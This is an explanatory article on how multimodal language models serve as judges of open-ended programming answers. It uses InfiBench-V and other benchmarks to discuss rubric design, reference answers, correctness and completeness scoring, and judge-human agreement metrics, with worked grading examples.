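# Multimodal models as judges of open-ended code answers: rubrics, reference answers and reliability

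## What it means for a model to grade a code answer

Many questions that programmers ask AI models have no single answer that a program could check. To score models on such questions, benchmark builders often use a second model, called the judge, to grade each answer. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method.) If a question includes a picture, the judge is usually multimodal, meaning that it accepts images as well as text.

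A typical question of this kind comes from Stack Overflow, a site where developers answer each other's questions. A Mac user had followed an online guide to change the colours of the Terminal, the window for typing commands, by adding a few lines to a settings file called .bash_profile. Every new Terminal window then opened with error messages, even after the user deleted the file. The user posted the added lines and a screenshot of the errors, and asked why this happened and how to fix it. The cause was that one line contained the web code for the "greater than" sign (an ampersand, the letters gt and a semicolon) instead of the sign itself. The command interpreter read the ampersand as the end of one command and "gt" as the name of the next, which explains one of the errors, "gt: command not found".

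A good answer finds that cause, explains it and gives a fix that works. It is hard to grade by machine because it can be worded in many ways.

### What tests and word matching miss

Unit tests, the usual way to grade code, run it on known inputs and compare the output with the expected one. A test for the Terminal question would have to run on a copy of the user's broken set-up. Even then it could check only the repair, and half of the question was why the errors appeared. In *From Code to Courtroom*, a review of model judges in software engineering, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) also note that writing thorough tests and configuring an environment for them is laborious. Some answers contain no code to test. In *CodeAssistBench (CAB)*, Kim, Garg and colleagues describe a GitHub exchange in which a user asks about mapping network ports, and the right reply is that the project hard-codes the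 proxy port and the user need not map anything else.

Keyword matching gives points for words or patterns that an expert expects in a good answer. For the Terminal question, the expert might choose "HTML entity", the technical name for such a web code. Keyword matching would then give no points to an answer that solves the problem by telling the user to retype the garbled "greater than" sign, and full marks to one that lists HTML entities as the fourth of five guesses.

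Text-overlap scores compare the answer with a reference solution. As Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) explains, F1 and ROUGE count shared words, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the two texts. All of them suit long passages better than commands. In the Terminal question, a broken line differs from a working one by a single symbol, which barely changes an overlap score. A correct explanation worded differently from the reference can also score below a wrong one that uses the same terms.

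People can grade all of these answers, but in a survey that He and colleagues cite, 84% of software-engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, money and practical knowledge it takes. Model judges are a cheaper substitute, and they are now used well beyond question answering. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) examines benchmarks including SWE-Atlas, which relies on yes-or-no verdicts from model judges to assess the completeness of answers, the thoroughness of tests and the maintainability of reorganised code.

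### InfiBench and InfiBench-V

In 2024 Li, Geng and colleagues, in *InfiBench*, tried to grade free-form coding answers without any judge, because they considered model judges costly and worried about privacy and bias. Their benchmark has 234 text-only questions from Stack Overflow in 15 programming languages. A domain expert rewrote each question as a short instruction, picked one or more of four scoring methods and wrote the exact criteria. Keyword matching covers 57% of the questions, unit tests 19%, and the other two methods 12% each. One of these gives the model a template with blanks to fill in, and the other measures ROUGE overlap with a shortened reference answer. Each question is worth one point, which the expert can divide by weight, so keywords weighted 2, 1, 1 and 1 earn 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 points.

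When Li and colleagues ran the original Stack Overflow answers through these rules, the officially accepted ones scored 52.90%. The best of the ten highest-voted answers to each question scored 65.18%, compared with 70.64% for GPT-4. Li and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that rewriting the questions protects the benchmark against memorised answers. That may be so, but the scores could also be low because the rules reject good answers in unexpected words, and because old forum posts couldn't follow a template that didn't exist yet. A separate experiment supports the view that the rules reject good answers. Human experts compared 100 pairs of model answers and found both answers correct in 34 of them. InfiBench's rules gave the same verdict in only 10 of those 34.

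The rules nevertheless agreed with humans more often than a GPT-4o judge did. Among pairs where both the method and the humans had a clear preference, InfiBench picked the same answer as the humans in 40 of 47 cases (85.1%), compared with 35 of 45 (77.8%) for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to long, helpful-sounding answers with invented content, which misled GPT-4o more often than they satisfied the keyword rules. This comparison should be treated with some caution because it rests on a few dozen pairs, and the human graders had also written InfiBench's criteria, so they probably favoured answers that met them.

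A year later, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the design to questions with images and added a judge in *VisCodex*. The August 2025 paper mainly presents a family of models that write code from pictures, but it also introduces a benchmark, InfiBench-V. The team started with about 1 million Stack Overflow questions that had an image and an accepted answer, and kept 40,000 that were recent and had drawn a lot of attention. GPT-4o then filtered out questions that could be answered from the text alone, which left 10,000. Domain experts chose 322 of these by hand and rewrote each one concisely, partly to keep models from reciting a thread from their training data. The set spans 13 languages, with 100 questions on web front ends, 95 on data science and machine learning, 75 on back ends, 41 on mobile and desktop apps, and 11 on IT operations, including the Terminal question.

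The filter was imperfect. A reader could probably solve the Terminal question without its screenshot, because the text repeats several of the error messages and includes the faulty line.

InfiBench-V has three scoring routes, and some questions use two of them:

- Keyword rules, as in InfiBench, with weights and logical conditions. A question about drawing a chart of virus variants over time has the keywords "stackplot" and "matplotlib", and GPT-4o grades the same answer as well.
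- Unit tests, for answers that consist mostly of code. One question asks for the position of an obstacle on the line between a player and a target in a JavaScript game. With a shot from (0, 0) to (10, 0) and an obstacle at distance 5, the code must return (5, 0).
- A GPT-4o judge, for answers that depend on explanation. It compares the answer with the accepted Stack Overflow answer and scores correctness and completeness separately. The Terminal question takes this route alone.

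GPT-4o therefore helped select the questions, graded some of the answers and was also one of the models tested. Its score of 79.9 was the highest in the comparison. These overlapping roles are a concern, but they don't prove favouritism. GPT-4o also came first on MMCode, another benchmark in the paper, which uses no judge and scores models by the share of problems they solve.

To validate the scores, Jiang and colleagues had three computer-science graduate students mark 500 answers as right or wrong, and used a threshold to turn the automatic scores into pass or fail. The automatic grades matched the students' in 86.07% of cases on average, while the students matched each other in 79.33%. The 86.07% covers keywords, tests and judge combined, so it does not show how well GPT-4o graded its own share of the questions.

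### The parts of a grading task

The candidate answer is the answer that the judge grades. The reference answer, or gold answer, is one that the benchmark's builders accept as good and give the judge for comparison. InfiBench-V and other benchmarks built on Stack Overflow, such as StackEval, use one. The rubric is the written set of criteria, with their scale and weights. InfiBench-V's rubric is very short. It gives up to 50 points for correctness, meaning that the answer's statements and code are right, and up to 50 for completeness, meaning that nothing necessary is missing. The judge assesses completeness by checking whether the candidate covers the critical elements of the reference answer.

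He et al. define the judge as a function of the type of evaluation T, the criteria C, the item to judge X and an optional reference R. It returns a result Y, such as a score or a ranking, and optionally an explanation and feedback. For InfiBench-V, C is correctness and completeness, X is the candidate answer, R is the accepted answer, and Y is the two scores. The formula has no separate place for the question or its image, although the InfiBench-V judge receives both. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, however, the judge by default gets the question, reference, rubric and candidate answer but not the image.

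The input T matters most in practice. In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer at a time. InfiBench-V and *PixelBench* (2026), a benchmark for pixel art, both work this way. Each call to PixelBench's judge contains one artwork and returns a whole number from 0 to 100. Scoring a new model's 100 artworks takes 100 calls, and older scores remain usable. The weakness is that a 70 for one question may not mean the same as a 70 for another.

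In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two answers. When Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o as a pairwise judge with human experts, they ran every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a preference only when both runs agreed. This method needs no scale, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, with 20 models making 190 pairs for each question. A preference also doesn't show whether the better answer is good, so Li and colleagues let the judge reply that both answers were correct or that both were wrong.

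### Measuring how good a judge is

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of the judge's verdicts that match a trusted label. When the label comes from a human grader, accuracy is often called agreement rate. Accuracy is easy to inflate. If 80 of 100 answers are good, a judge that accepts everything is 80% accurate without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) instead reports two rates, the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail. The judge that accepts everything would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

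Cohen's kappa deals with the same problem in one number by subtracting the matches that chance alone would produce. Its formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement one would expect if both sides kept their overall acceptance rates but handed out verdicts at random. A kappa of 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose a judge and a human grade 100 answers with these results:

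| | Human accepts | Human rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 72 + 12 = 84 answers, so p_o is 0.84. Each accepts 80%, so by chance they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes p_e 0.68. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50, so their 84% agreement is only halfway between the 68% expected by chance and perfect agreement. The problem shows up in the table, where the judge accepted 8 of the 20 answers that the human rejected.

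The same arithmetic gives a rough kappa for the InfiBench-V check. The five models in the check average about 70 points on the full benchmark. If the automatic scores and the students each passed about 70% of the answers (an assumption, since an average score is not a pass rate), chance agreement would be 58%, and the 86.07% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.67. The kappa for the students' agreement with one another would be about 0.51.

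Kappa is undefined when both sides give every answer the same label, because p_e equals 1 and the formula divides by zero. This happened on some questions in *Legal Research Bench* (2026). Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects more answers. In that benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a slightly higher kappa than GPT-5.4 (0.726 against 0.715), but it wrongly rejected answers about three times as often as it wrongly accepted them. *Legal Research Bench* chose GPT-5.4, whose errors were nearly balanced.

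Rank correlation measures whether the judge puts answers or models in the same order as people do. The common version is Spearman's, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Without ties it is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a judge ranks five models as people do except for swapping two neighbours, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.90. A judge that scores every model ten points too high still gets a correlation of 1, so a high rank correlation is good evidence for a leaderboard's order but little evidence that any single score is accurate.

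A judge can look much more reliable by its agreement rate than by its kappa. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for image generation, compared judges with people on yes-or-no checklists. Gemini 3 Pro had an agreement rate of 0.853, a Spearman correlation of 0.862 and a kappa of 0.642. GPT-5.4 had almost the same agreement rate, 0.854, but a lower correlation of 0.834 and a lower kappa of 0.618.

### Which models serve as judges

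Benchmarks for visual work now use very recent models as judges. *FigmaEval* (2026), which covers interface design, uses Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash together. *PixelBench* uses GPT-6 Astra, as does *Frontier3DBench* (2026), which covers 3D scenes that coding agents build. *VibePrevisBench* (2026), in which agents program animated scenes, uses Gemini 4. All four benchmarks date from November 2026.

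The judges used for written answers about code tend to be slightly older. *Harness Annealing* (2026) has GPT-5.5 grade answers about code repositories. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer, and scores correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning from 1 to 20 each. This is close to the InfiBench-V design, but without the screenshot. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same kind of question, so that no judge grades a model from its own family. Some researchers prefer judges with downloadable weights, such as Qwen3.5-122B and Kimi K2.6 in *Vision2Code* (2026), a benchmark for turning images into code.

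Research on judges' errors lags behind this practice. Most published measurements cover models no newer than GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and many cover GPT-4o or weaker models. Some new benchmarks have also launched with old judges. *VCode* (2025), for example, compared models as strong as GPT-5 but used GPT-4o-mini as its main automatic evaluator. An error rate measured for GPT-4o may be far from the rate for GPT-6 Astra. Of the 42 studies of software judges that He and colleagues had found by August 2025, 27 dealt with generated code and only two with answers to software questions, so much of what is known about judges for questions like the Terminal one comes from related tasks.

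## How a scoring rubric is written and applied

The judge receives the rubric as part of its prompt. Jiang and colleagues published the full prompt given to GPT-4o, the judge for InfiBench-V.

### The InfiBench-V judge prompt

The prompt first gives GPT-4o the role of "professional code assistant evaluation expert" and the task of assessing an answer against the reference answer. It then describes the question as a text and a screenshot, which may contain code, error messages or part of an interface, and instructs the judge to consider both. A note directly above the screenshot repeats this instruction.

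The next instruction is for GPT-4o to read the question and look at its screenshot, then read the candidate answer, and finally compare it with the reference answer. The four inputs appear in the same order.

The next two criteria, correctness and completeness (measured against the reference answer), are worth 50 points each. Correctness covers both accuracy and whether the answer addresses the problem without misleading the user.

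GPT-4o must justify its view on each criterion before it gives the two scores and their total. A model writes its output from beginning to end, so a justification can influence the score only if it comes first. StackEval has measured this effect. Written justifications also let people check the scores.

### What the prompt leaves open

The prompt doesn't describe any score between 0 and 50, so GPT-4o has no guidance on whether a correct diagnosis with a faulty fix earns 20, 30 or 40 points. In one published example, an answer about a phone app received 35 for correctness and 25 for completeness. By contrast, *PersonalPlan* (2026), which deals with AI tutoring in programming, gives its judges a five-point scale with concrete descriptions of what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5.

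The rubric also has no rule for valid solutions that differ from the reference. The chart question from InfiBench-V has "stackplot" as a keyword, so its reference answer probably uses that function. An answer that drew the same chart with another library would solve the problem, but a judge that applied the completeness criterion literally could still take points off.

Finally, the prompt has no rule for extra material, and GPT-4o treated it inconsistently. The candidate answer to the Terminal question found the faulty line, then added advice about file permissions, hidden characters and recreating the file. GPT-4o praised these additions and gave the answer 100. In a case about the web framework Ruby on Rails, it called the additional explanation helpful but not strictly necessary, and gave 45 out of 50 on each of the two criteria. Its justifications mention no other fault, so it apparently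 deducted the other ten points for length. Two cases are too few to show how common this inconsistency is.

### One scale, several scales or a checklist

The simplest rubric has a single scale. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, score answers to beginners' Python questions from 0 to 5, depending on how well they cover the main teaching points of an expert's answer. They adjusted the judge's prompt to match an expert's scores on 100 sample answers, half of them padded and half short but incomplete. The judge then gave the expert's exact score in 55% of cases and a score within one point in 91.66%. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the team adjusted the prompt on the same 100 answers. A single score also doesn't show whether an answer that got a 3 left something out or got something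 wrong.

*SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses five scales instead. The benchmark has 720 questions about 15 Python projects. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores each answer from 1 to 20 on correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and coherence. It grades every answer five times without knowing which system wrote it. A majority vote decides the score for each criterion, and the five scores are added to give a total out of 100. On a 20-point scale, five runs can produce five different scores, and the protocol doesn't specify what happens when there is no majority.

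The SWE-QA prompt specifies some things that the InfiBench-V prompt leaves out. It defines bands of scores. For correctness, 16 to 19 means only trivial inaccuracies, and 12 to 15 means errors that affect understanding. When in doubt, the judge must choose the lower band. The judge should deduct relevance points for extra material unless it is clearly relevant and accurate. However, the judge must also lower the score for any deviation from the reference, so valid alternatives fare even worse than under the InfiBench-V prompt. The judge is also forbidden to give explanations, so nobody can see why an answer lost points.

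Adding up scores from five equally weighted scales can make a bad answer look mediocre. Without access to the projects' code, the model Kimi K2 averaged 7.41 for correctness and 4.93 for completeness, but 15.23 for relevance and 15.75 for clarity. Its total was 51.47, and 60% of that came from relevance and clarity. The rubric seems to be the cause, because three software engineers who used it produced the same pattern. They gave GPT-5.1's answers, also written without access to the code, an average of 8.75 for correctness and 18.02 for relevance. InfiBench-V largely avoids this problem because it has no separate points for relevance or clarity.

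The third design is a checklist for each question. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), one of the benchmarks that rely on yes-or-no verdicts, has 124 questions about codebases, with an average of 10.5 checklist items each. Software engineers wrote the items, and Claude Opus 4.5 is the judge. In the published prompt for a related task, reorganising code, the judge sees one item at a time and must decide only whether the answer meets it, not whether the item is a good one. To allow for alternative solutions, the answer doesn't need to match every example that an item lists after words like "such as". The main argument for yes-or-no items, given in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), is that a graded scale needs extra design work and much more subjective calibration.

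A checklist needs a rule for turning the verdicts on its items into a score. SWE Atlas uses a very strict rule, under which an answer passes only if it meets every item. In one question, the model has to explain why an email service sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 ran the software, reproduced the fault and traced it step by step, but its answer failed because it never tested a reply that matched no contact. This rule identifies answers that a developer could rely on completely, but it doesn't distinguish an answer that misses one item from one that misses them all.

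### Tests of question-specific rubrics

Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025), in *Rubric Is All You Need*, compared general and question-specific rubrics for grading students' Java code. They used two datasets, one with 80 submissions to a university exam worth 35 marks and the other with 150 submissions to 25 algorithm puzzles from a practice website.

A question-specific rubric can give marks for the steps of a solution. For example, the rubric for a puzzle about whether two words are anagrams lists three accepted methods. One method adds to a letter's count each time it appears in the first word and subtracts each time it appears in the second, with one mark for each of four steps. Another sorts the letters of both words and compares the results, with two marks for each step. The judge identifies the student's method, then marks its steps, so a correct solution doesn't lose marks for differing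 from the model solution.

A panel of models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded both sets with both kinds of rubric. The table compares the panel's marks with those of human graders. To calculate kappa, the team sorted the marks into five bands.

| | General rubric | Question-specific rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Exam, Spearman correlation | 0.909 | 0.902 |
| Exam, kappa | 0.512 | 0.545 |
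| Puzzles, Spearman correlation | 0.510 | 0.763 |
| Puzzles, kappa | 0.156 | 0.646 |

The specific rubrics made little difference on the exam but a large difference on the puzzles. Pathak and colleagues' plausible explanation is that the exam answers resembled the model solution, which the judges received with either rubric, while the puzzles allowed many different approaches.

The gain on the puzzles may be smaller than it looks, though. The human graders had also used the question-specific rubrics, which made it easier for judges given the same rubrics to match their grades. Part of the gain could also come from the step of identifying the student's method. The experiment is good evidence that judges can follow a detailed rubric, but weaker evidence that such a rubric makes grades more accurate.

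How the judge receives the rubric also affects its marks, and the order of the items can too. When GPT-4o-mini saw the whole exam rubric at once, its marks averaged 2.9 points out of 35 above the human marks. When it saw one item at a time, they averaged 11.5 points below, and kappa fell from 0.598 to 0.302. Pathak and colleagues conclude that a judge should see the entire rubric. That advice may not hold for every judge, because Claude Opus 4.5 reached a kappa of 0.88 with human graders on 200 single items from SWE Atlas. Opus 4.5 is a much stronger model, and the SWE Atlas items are written to make sense alone. An exam step such as "Add the new player to the list" is harder to judge without the steps before it.

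Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) spent about 12 person-hours on each rubric for *RubberDuckBench*, a benchmark of only 15 questions adapted from code-review comments on GitHub. They wrote small programs to prove the right answers, drafted criteria and revised them after reading a sample of model answers. Every answer starts with full marks and loses points for errors, more for false statements than for omissions.

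One question asks whether two ways of looking up an entry in a C++ map, `at` and square brackets, differ in a given piece of code. Its rubric has seven points: two for recognising that they differ, three for explaining what each does when the entry doesn't exist, and two for explaining that square brackets don't work in a function that promises not to change the data. An answer that leaves open whether they differ loses one point, and an answer that says they don't differ loses two.

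The 20 models in the comparison averaged 60.17%, and Grok 4 came first with 69.29%. Most of these points were partial credit, and no model answered more than two questions perfectly in all three attempts. Unlike a single quality score, the rubrics separate false statements from omissions, so they also showed that o3, which came fifth overall, made false statements in answers to 10 of the 15 questions.

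Three authors independently graded every answer. Their intraclass correlation, which measures how closely graders' scores match, was 0.991, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model judge reached only 0.709, with errors of more than 20% in some cases, so the team didn't use it.

### A rubric for the Ruby on Rails question

The Ruby on Rails question in InfiBench-V concerns three database tables, A, B and C, which are related like customers, orders and shops. A customer has many orders and so does a shop, but each order belongs to one customer and one shop. The user wants to load a customer together with the orders and their shops.

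The candidate answer correctly loads the shops through the orders. However, it also includes an instruction to declare that each order has many shops, and its query uses the plural name from that declaration. The query would fail because Rails would search the shop table for a column of order numbers that doesn't exist. It would also fail if the user had already declared the link correctly, because Rails wouldn't recognize the plural name. The answer includes advice to adjust the query if the tables are linked differently, but the user had already explained in the question how they are linked.

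GPT-4o missed the mistake. It called the query valid and the explanation technically correct, and gave 45 out of 50 for correctness and 45 for completeness.

A rubric for this question alone could replace the general 50-point correctness score:

| Item | Points | Candidate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Loads C through B | 15 | 15 |
| The query works when A and C each have many records in B (placeholder names are fine) | 15 | 0 |
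| Says nothing false about how B and C are linked | 10 | 0 |
| Still selects the record in A by its id | 5 | 5 |
| Uses syntax that works in Rails 2.3.5, the user's version | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 25 |

Under this rubric, the candidate answer gets 25 points instead of 45, so its total would fall from 90 to 70 if GPT-4o's completeness score stayed the same. The accepted answer would pass a basic test for any such rubric by getting full marks, because according to GPT-4o's summary it simply loads C through B and makes no claims about the declarations. GPT-4o might still have missed the candidate's mistake, but it would have had to answer a direct question about it.

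### Who writes the rubric

Experts wrote the rubric for *Trace2Eval* (2026), which evaluates the work of coding agents, as other experts did for SWE Atlas and RubberDuckBench. The Trace2Eval experts chose 11 criteria, described what earns 0, 1 or 2 points on each, and weighted accuracy at 50%, code quality at 35% and user experience at 15%. The team then had to refine these instructions for the model judges, which reached human-level agreement on only some of the criteria.

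Since expert time is expensive, many researchers have a model write the rubric. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The model reads the question without seeing any answers, works out what a strong answer should cover and where answers are likely to fail, and writes four to seven points that a judge can check separately.

Rubrics written by models have so far been much worse than human ones. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers in 1,147 pairs, 23.9% of them about coding. They tested models including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with rubrics the judges wrote themselves. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because the team deliberately chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer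 was longer or better formatted. The judges' rubrics were weakest on requirements that the question implies but does not state. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly found that models without special preparation write generic rubrics that leave out important details, although its tests were on health and research questions.

Rubrics written by newer models still differ from those written by experts. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tested rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 on health questions. It changed existing answers to satisfy a model's rubric, then checked whether they also did better on an expert's rubric. They improved little with the rubrics from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5, and not at all with those from Qwen3.8-27B. However, changes that made an answer worse by one rubric usually made it worse by the other. If this also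 applies to code, a model-written rubric would be more useful for catching bad answers than for ranking good ones. Training models to write rubrics may help. In *GenRubric* (2026), small models trained this way agreed with expert rubrics better than general-purpose models did.

### Whether rubrics only move the subjectivity

A common objection to detailed rubrics is that they only move subjectivity from the judge to the rubric's author. This is partly true. In the Ruby rubric, both failed items come from the same mistake. Another author could reasonably combine them into one item worth 15 points and give 25 points for loading C through B, which would raise the candidate's score from 25 to 35. RubberDuckBench involves similar choices. Its C++ rubric deducts two points if an answer treats missing entries as an important concern, because they can't occur in that code, but some programmers would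 call the same remark a sensible warning.

Moving subjective decisions from the judge to the rubric's author is still useful because the author makes each decision once, for all answers. A judge with a general rubric has to decide again every time, as GPT-4o did with extra material. Other people can also challenge the author's decisions before grading starts. Raghavendra and colleagues had three experts review their rubrics and removed items that at least two of them found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. For *RubricBench*, two people separately wrote a version of each rubric, and a senior reviewer kept only the points of consensus. These checks can catch one author's peculiar views, but not a bias that all the experts share.

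Rubric writers must also decide whether to look at model answers while they write. Zhang and colleagues didn't allow it, so that nobody could tailor the criteria to a particular answer. Mohammed and colleagues revised their rubrics after reading real answers, which helps find valid solutions the writers hadn't expected. Benchmark designers could get both advantages by revising their rubrics using answers from models they won't rank.

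Applying a rubric is also partly subjective. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), people and OpenAI's o1 used the same rubric to rate feedback from teaching assistants and models. The people agreed with each other about 80% of the time, but with o1 only about 70% of the time. Only the people had practised using the rubric beforehand, so part of their shared standard was probably never written down. The same may be true of RubberDuckBench, where the graders belonged to the team that had spent many hours discussing the rubrics, while the model judge had only the written text.

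## Correctness and completeness as two scores

An answer can fail a programmer by containing something false or by leaving something out, and InfiBench-V's two criteria are meant to separate these faults. Correctness is the share of what the answer says that is right. Completeness is the share of what the question needs that the answer says. As fractions:

correctness = right claims / all claims in the answer

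completeness = required points covered / all required points

Suppose an answer makes five claims, four of them right, and covers two of the four points it should cover. It is 80% correct and 50% complete, which would give it 40 + 25 = 65 points on InfiBench-V's scale. Search engineers call these measures precision and recall. A point counts as covered here even if the answer gets it wrong. If the answer had to get the point right, one error would lower both scores.

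Padding an answer with true claims can raise its correctness score, because the score depends on the share of claims that are right. If the same answer included five more true but trivial remarks, nine of its ten claims would be right, and its score would rise from 40 to 45 out of 50 with the error still in place. An answer consisting of one true sentence would earn all 50 points.

Completeness has to be measured against a standard from outside the answer. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, uses a checklist. In an example about muscle contraction, an answer that meets two of three criteria gets 2/3 × 10 = 6.67 points. The rating form in *Play Favorites* (2025) is looser, with five options for how much of the necessary information the answer contains: none, less than half, about half, most or all. InfiBench-V uses the critical elements of the reference answer.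 *XDomainBench* (2026), which tests scientific reasoning, also has its judge return separate scores for correctness and completeness, but it puts the comparison with the reference under correctness. Two benchmarks can therefore use the same labels for different measurements.

InfiBench-V's judge, GPT-4o, estimates both scores without counting claims or points. The scores overlap because the prompt's correctness criterion includes whether the answer addresses the problem. An answer that ignores half of the problem could therefore be marked down for both correctness and completeness.

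### What the total hides

A correct but half-finished answer might get 50 for correctness and 25 for completeness. An answer that covers everything but whose code fails might get 25 and 50. Both total 75, but a user can build on the first answer and ask about the rest, while with the second they may spend an hour finding out why the code doesn't work. Multiplying the scores or taking the lower one wouldn't help, because any formula that treats the two criteria alike gives both answers the same result. The simplest remedy is to publish both scores.

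Adding the two scores also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a lower score on the other. In the check against student graders, InfiBench-V's pass mark was 85 points, so an answer with full marks for completeness could lose 15 points for errors and still pass.

Shah, Genc and Araci (2024), in *StackEval*, use a scale that doesn't allow this. StackEval has 925 text-only questions, mostly from Stack Overflow, and its judge gives each answer one score from 0 to 3:

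| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | Highly accurate, detailed and useful |
| 2 | Accurate and relevant, and covers the main points well enough for the user to proceed |
| 1 | Partly right, but with significant inaccuracies or important gaps |
| 0 | Incorrect, irrelevant or seriously misleading |

Scores of 2 and 3 count as accepted. An answer has to do well on accuracy, completeness and relevance, and any deficiency that sends the user searching again makes it unacceptable. Both 75-point answers would fail, but the scale still doesn't distinguish between them because a score of 1 can mean either errors or gaps. The scale is therefore better for judging whether an answer is good enough to use, but worse for identifying what is wrong with it.

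All-or-nothing scoring is also sensitive to the number of criteria. If an answer has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all of them is 86% with three criteria and 60% with ten. A low pass rate can therefore come from long checklists as well as from weak models. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a study of questions about the EU AI Act, reports both the share of criteria failed and the share of questions with at least one failure. Neither rate was significantly related to a question's difficulty once the analysis controlled for the number of correctness criteria.

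*InvisibleBench* (2025), which evaluates AI companions for caregivers, combines the two approaches. Its judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores several dimensions from 0 to 3, but a response with certain faults fails regardless of its other scores. A benchmark for code answers could likewise add up points but automatically fail any answer that contains, for example, a command that deletes the user's files.

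### The Terminal verdict

Jiang and colleagues publish GPT-4o's verdict on the Terminal answer without criticising it. The objections below are based on the printed answer, and other programmers may weigh them differently.

GPT-4o gave the answer 50 out of 50 on both criteria, and it was right that the answer finds and corrects the faulty line. But the answer then attributes the errors to extra spaces in the line that sets the prompt, the text shown before each command. Those spaces are inside quotation marks and couldn't have caused the errors. The answer's replacement for that line also repeats the mistake it had just corrected, because it contains the web code twice. The code is harmless to the command interpreter inside quotation marks, but the user's prompt would display "&amp;gt;&amp;gt;" instead of two "greater than" signs.

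GPT-4o also called the advice on file permissions reasonable given the symptoms, although the reference answer doesn't include it. One of the errors was "/dev/null: Permission denied", but the web code explains that error too. Its semicolon ended the "gt" command, so the interpreter tried to run /dev/null, a place for discarding output, as a program. Changing the permissions of the settings file would not fix that.

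A complete answer arguably needs four things: the cause, how it produced the errors, a corrected line, and why deleting the file didn't help. This answer gives the cause and the corrected line but doesn't explain how the errors arose or why they continued after the deletion. They may have continued because a window that is already open keeps its old settings. GPT-4o could still give full marks because it measured completeness against the reference, which is explicitly limited to the web code.

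On a strict count, the answer covers two of the four points, which gives it 25 out of 50 for completeness. Five of its seven claims might be correct, if the general advice counts as right, which gives it about 36 out of 50 for correctness. The total of 61 seems too harsh for an answer that would probably stop the errors and might well earn a 2 from StackEval, but 100 is too generous for one with a visible fault in its code.

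### The Flutter verdict

The other case concerns an app built with Flutter, a toolkit for phone and desktop apps. The user wants a square centred on the point where someone clicks, but it appears in seemingly random places. The candidate answer explains that the drawing function takes the square's top-left corner, so the code must subtract half the square's width and height from the click position. GPT-4o gave this answer 35 for correctness and 25 for completeness. Jiang and colleagues print only the scores for this case, so the reasons are unknown.

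The answer calculates `left` and `top` correctly but passes them in that order, and the user's class expects `top` first. If someone clicks at (200, 100), the answer computes a left edge of 175 and a top edge of 75. The class uses 175 as the top edge and 75 as the left, so the square appears centred on (100, 200). A test click at (100, 100) would not reveal the fault because both coordinates are the same.

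The diagnosis is doubtful too. A missing half-width would shift every square by the same 25 units, which wouldn't look random. A more likely cause is that the click position and the square use different coordinate systems. The sprite library's source file *sprite_box.dart* converts a click position into an object's own coordinates before checking whether the click hit that object, and the candidate answer doesn't do this conversion. This is still a guess, because the user's printed code has other faults, but the low completeness score suggests that the reference contained something important that the answer lacked.

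Thirty-five points may be fair if correctness means the share of statements that are right. But the answer fails the user, and it would get at most a 1 on StackEval's scale.

### Four hard cases

A correct alternative to the reference should get full marks for correctness, but its completeness score depends on how the required points are worded. In the chart question, the user also wanted to know what such a chart is called. An answer that uses only the pandas library can meet the points "names the chart type" and "draws it", but not "uses stackplot".

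An answer can also be right for a different version of the software. The user in the Ruby question had Rails 2.3.5, and the query methods `where` and `includes` were added in Rails 3. An answer that uses them would be good advice for most Rails users today, but it is incorrect here because the question names the version. If the question hadn't named one, it would be fairer to score the answer as correct and lower its completeness score if it didn't mention the version it needs.

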